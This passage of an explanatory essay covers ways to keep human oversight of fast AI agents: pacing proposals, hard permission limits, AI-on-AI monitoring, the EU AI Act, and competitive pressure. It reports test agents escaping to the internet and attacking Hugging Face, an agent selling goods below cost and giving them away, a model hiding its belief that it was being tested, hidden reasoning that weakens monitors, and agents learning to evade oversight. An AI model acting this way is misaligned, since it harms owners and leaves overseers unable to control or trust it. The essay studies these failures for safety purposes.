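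Most proposals made in 2026 would instead slow AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports on a July statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its signers, who included senior executives, asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies already needed to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

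In November, Amodei (2026) followed this with an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It includes a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve their successors. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build future ones, and an official agency could extend the wait. The outline also includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

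Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The length of a wait limits what people can do during it. An assessment like METR's at Anthropic, which took 11 weeks, would fit into 90 days but not into 60 or 14.

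Each wait delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 20 per cent faster. In a 60-day wait, the company does what would have taken 50 days with the new model, so it loses ten days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and estimated that a 60-day wait at each generation would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. Both delays are shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

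*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the same forecasting model, so its figures are not independent evidence. Lifland found that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, but that postponing a training run by six weeks while research continued would delay it by only two or three days. He supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and would also limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks the driver needs to stop and that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 km/h.

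David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would get rules that suit them and keep out competitors. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that big AI companies can absorb the fixed costs of complying, while the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. This is a fair criticism of compulsory audits and assessments if they apply to small developers. It is a weaker criticism of the waiting period, which would cover only frontier models significantly more capable than earlier ones. A small firm that adapts an existing model for its customers would rarely build a model that capable.

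Sacks would rely on the courts instead. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that product liability should discipline AI companies, and that they can slow down without asking for anything in return. Amodei wants to keep liability but add regulation, according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it pays victims only after the harm. That may be enough when an agent empties a bank account, though it is little use if the damage is irreversible or costs more than the company owns.

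### Setting limits in advance

People don't have to react quickly to stop an action the machine can't take. In an experiment described in *Regulating AI Agents*, Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office vending machine and repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes for less than they cost. When a later version ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

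A rule against selling below cost would have prevented the losses on the cubes. A list of permitted goods would have excluded live fish, which hardly anyone would have thought to ban. But such a list also blocks good ideas. Claude found suppliers for speciality drinks that staff wanted, and with a list it would have had to wait for a person to add each drink.

The limits need to be somewhere the agent cannot change them. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) recommend using controls outside an agent's reasoning model to restrict its permissions. For example, a payment system that rejects sums above £500 will block a larger payment even if the model misreads its instruction not to exceed that limit or finds a reason to ignore it.

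A fast agent usually needs more than one limit. If it can make 1,000 payments an hour, a limit of £500 on each still lets it spend £500,000 an hour, so it also needs a limit on the total. Delays can make errors reversible. If staff usually need two hours to spot a fault, a bank that holds payments for a day gives them time to cancel the bad ones. The agent can keep working at full speed in the meantime, as long as nothing else depends on the money arriving.

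Limits set in advance fail when nobody foresees a way around them, as when OpenAI's test agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. Limits also become outdated as an agent gains new tools. Nannini and colleagues advise companies to begin with a full list of what an agent can do, which data and systems it can reach, and whom it affects. Someone has to redo this list whenever the agent changes.

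### Letting fast AI check fast AI

An AI monitor can read an agent's work as quickly as the agent produces it, and people can then review the few cases it flags. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation right after it replies. The rating takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. The system flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the most serious ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

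A monitor that wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless conversations still produces many false alarms when harm is rare. If 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful and the monitor catches 78 per cent of them, it would flag 780 harmful conversations and nearly 10,000 harmless ones. Claude therefore gives each conversation a priority score, so that staff know which to review first.

The 78 per cent figure measures how often one AI system agreed with another. If the stronger classifier overlooks some kind of harm, the figure won't show it. A third system could check the classifier, but then someone would have to check the third system. Adding checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of attacks will together miss 1 per cent if their errors are independent. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, they may still miss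 10 per cent.

People can break this chain by checking a random sample themselves. If a reviewer examines 300 of a monitor's decisions and finds no mistakes, she can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 per cent. The check takes the same time whether the monitor made a thousand decisions that day or a billion. But a sample of 300 will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a million decisions, and a deceptive monitor might fail only in such rare cases.

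Monitors that read what a model writes may also become less useful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers in the field of interpretability are therefore trying to read a model's internal activity directly.

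In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two copies of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in words. One copy writes a description of the activity, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from that description. The better the match, the more information the description must contain. The method revealed cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. However, the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a description can be false or hard to understand. The researchers therefore checked their findings by other methods.

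Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools. In a December 2026 update, Lindsey cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A company can still use an unreliable monitor as an extra check, but removing other safeguards because the monitor found nothing would be risky.

### Speeding people up

AI can also help people respond faster, as it did when Hugging Face used agents to analyse its logs in hours instead of days. But faster analysis shortens only part of the response. Suppose a team takes 10 minutes to notice a fault, an hour to understand it, 30 minutes to decide what to do and 20 minutes to do it. If AI cuts the first two steps to a minute each, the team still needs 52 minutes instead of two hours. Under Amdahl's law, the 50 minutes spent deciding and acting limit the speedup to 2.4 times, however fast the first two steps become.

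The team could save more time by letting AI make the decision, but that would be delegating the decision rather than helping the team make it faster. Summaries also involve some delegation, because an AI system chooses what people see. People who rely on summaries may also lose the skill to notice when one is wrong.

Institutions are harder to speed up than individuals. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. AI could help a legislature draft a bill in an afternoon, but the members would still have to hear from the people the bill affects and agree on what they want. Skipping those steps to save time would make the legislature less democratic.

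Brain emulation could in theory remove the biological limits on how fast people think. An emulated person running at 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson treats as typical, would have about four minutes to think during a biological person's quarter-second reaction. Nobody knows how to make such an emulation. An emulated person could also act before biological people could check on it, so they would still have to trust a faster agent, though one with human motives.

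OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, OpenAI's chief executive would let the limits rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grow. It is unclear how anyone would measure human capabilities. If they include everything people can do with AI tools, better AI would automatically raise its own limit.

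### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output, and to stop the system safely with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The article requires more oversight for riskier and more autonomous systems, but it doesn't specify how quickly anyone must be able to intervene.

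Many AI agents fall outside these rules. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but generally not one that writes and deploys code. The EU has also delayed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

Legal scholars doubt that Article 14 suits agents even where it applies. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. Agents, however, adapt, use new tools and work largely without people. Nannini and colleagues add that an agent trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, may learn to evade oversight. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

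Even if someone presses the stop button in time, an agent may have no safe state to stop in. Suppose an agent is switching its owner to a cheaper insurer and has cancelled the old policy but not yet bought the new one. Stopping it then leaves her uninsured. A rollback can restore the agent's own records, but it can't make the old insurer take her back. Designers can reduce this risk by making the agent buy the new policy first.

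### Which approaches survive competition?

| Approach | What it needs | How it fails | Under competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the machine | A rule that applies to all rivals | The delay is too short, or a rival ignores it | Weak unless an authority enforces it |
| Set limits in advance | Foresight, and controls the machine cannot change | The machine finds a harmful action that the limits allow | Good where the owner would bear the loss, weaker where others would |
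| Have AI check AI | Monitors with different weaknesses | The monitor and the machine share a blind spot | Strong, because it costs little time |
| Speed people up | Accurate summaries and skilled people | Decisions stay slow, or people stop thinking for themselves | Strong, but rivals' machines get faster too |

The approaches that give people more time are the hardest to sustain against rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies this problem from game theory to AI companies. Each company might prefer that they all slow down, but each gains by going faster, whatever the others do.

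Public agreement has not solved this. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday in September 2026. They signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month. By early December, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei recommends for everyone, which The Straits Times sees as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals.

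Financial markets have the same problem even though regulators can enforce a rule on every exchange. Trading halts have remained in use because they are compulsory. IEX has survived as a small exchange by marketing its delay as protection, but its larger US rivals still match orders continuously. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every five seconds until it switched to continuous trading in 2020.

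Within one country, a law could remove the advantage of cheating, but the people who write it may have their own interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the industry should regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Independent regulators could decide how long a wait should last, but they would need staff who understand the technology and a way to see what happens inside the companies.

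No government can impose such a law on a rival state. Amodei thinks the United States has enough of a lead over China to take reasonable precautions, and wants to protect that lead by restricting chip exports. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. Each side would need a way to check that the other was keeping its promises. A waiting period is especially hard to check from outside, because a company could secretly use its new model for research without releasing anything. Evaluators inside the companies could look for this, but China and the United States would each have to let in inspectors the other trusted.
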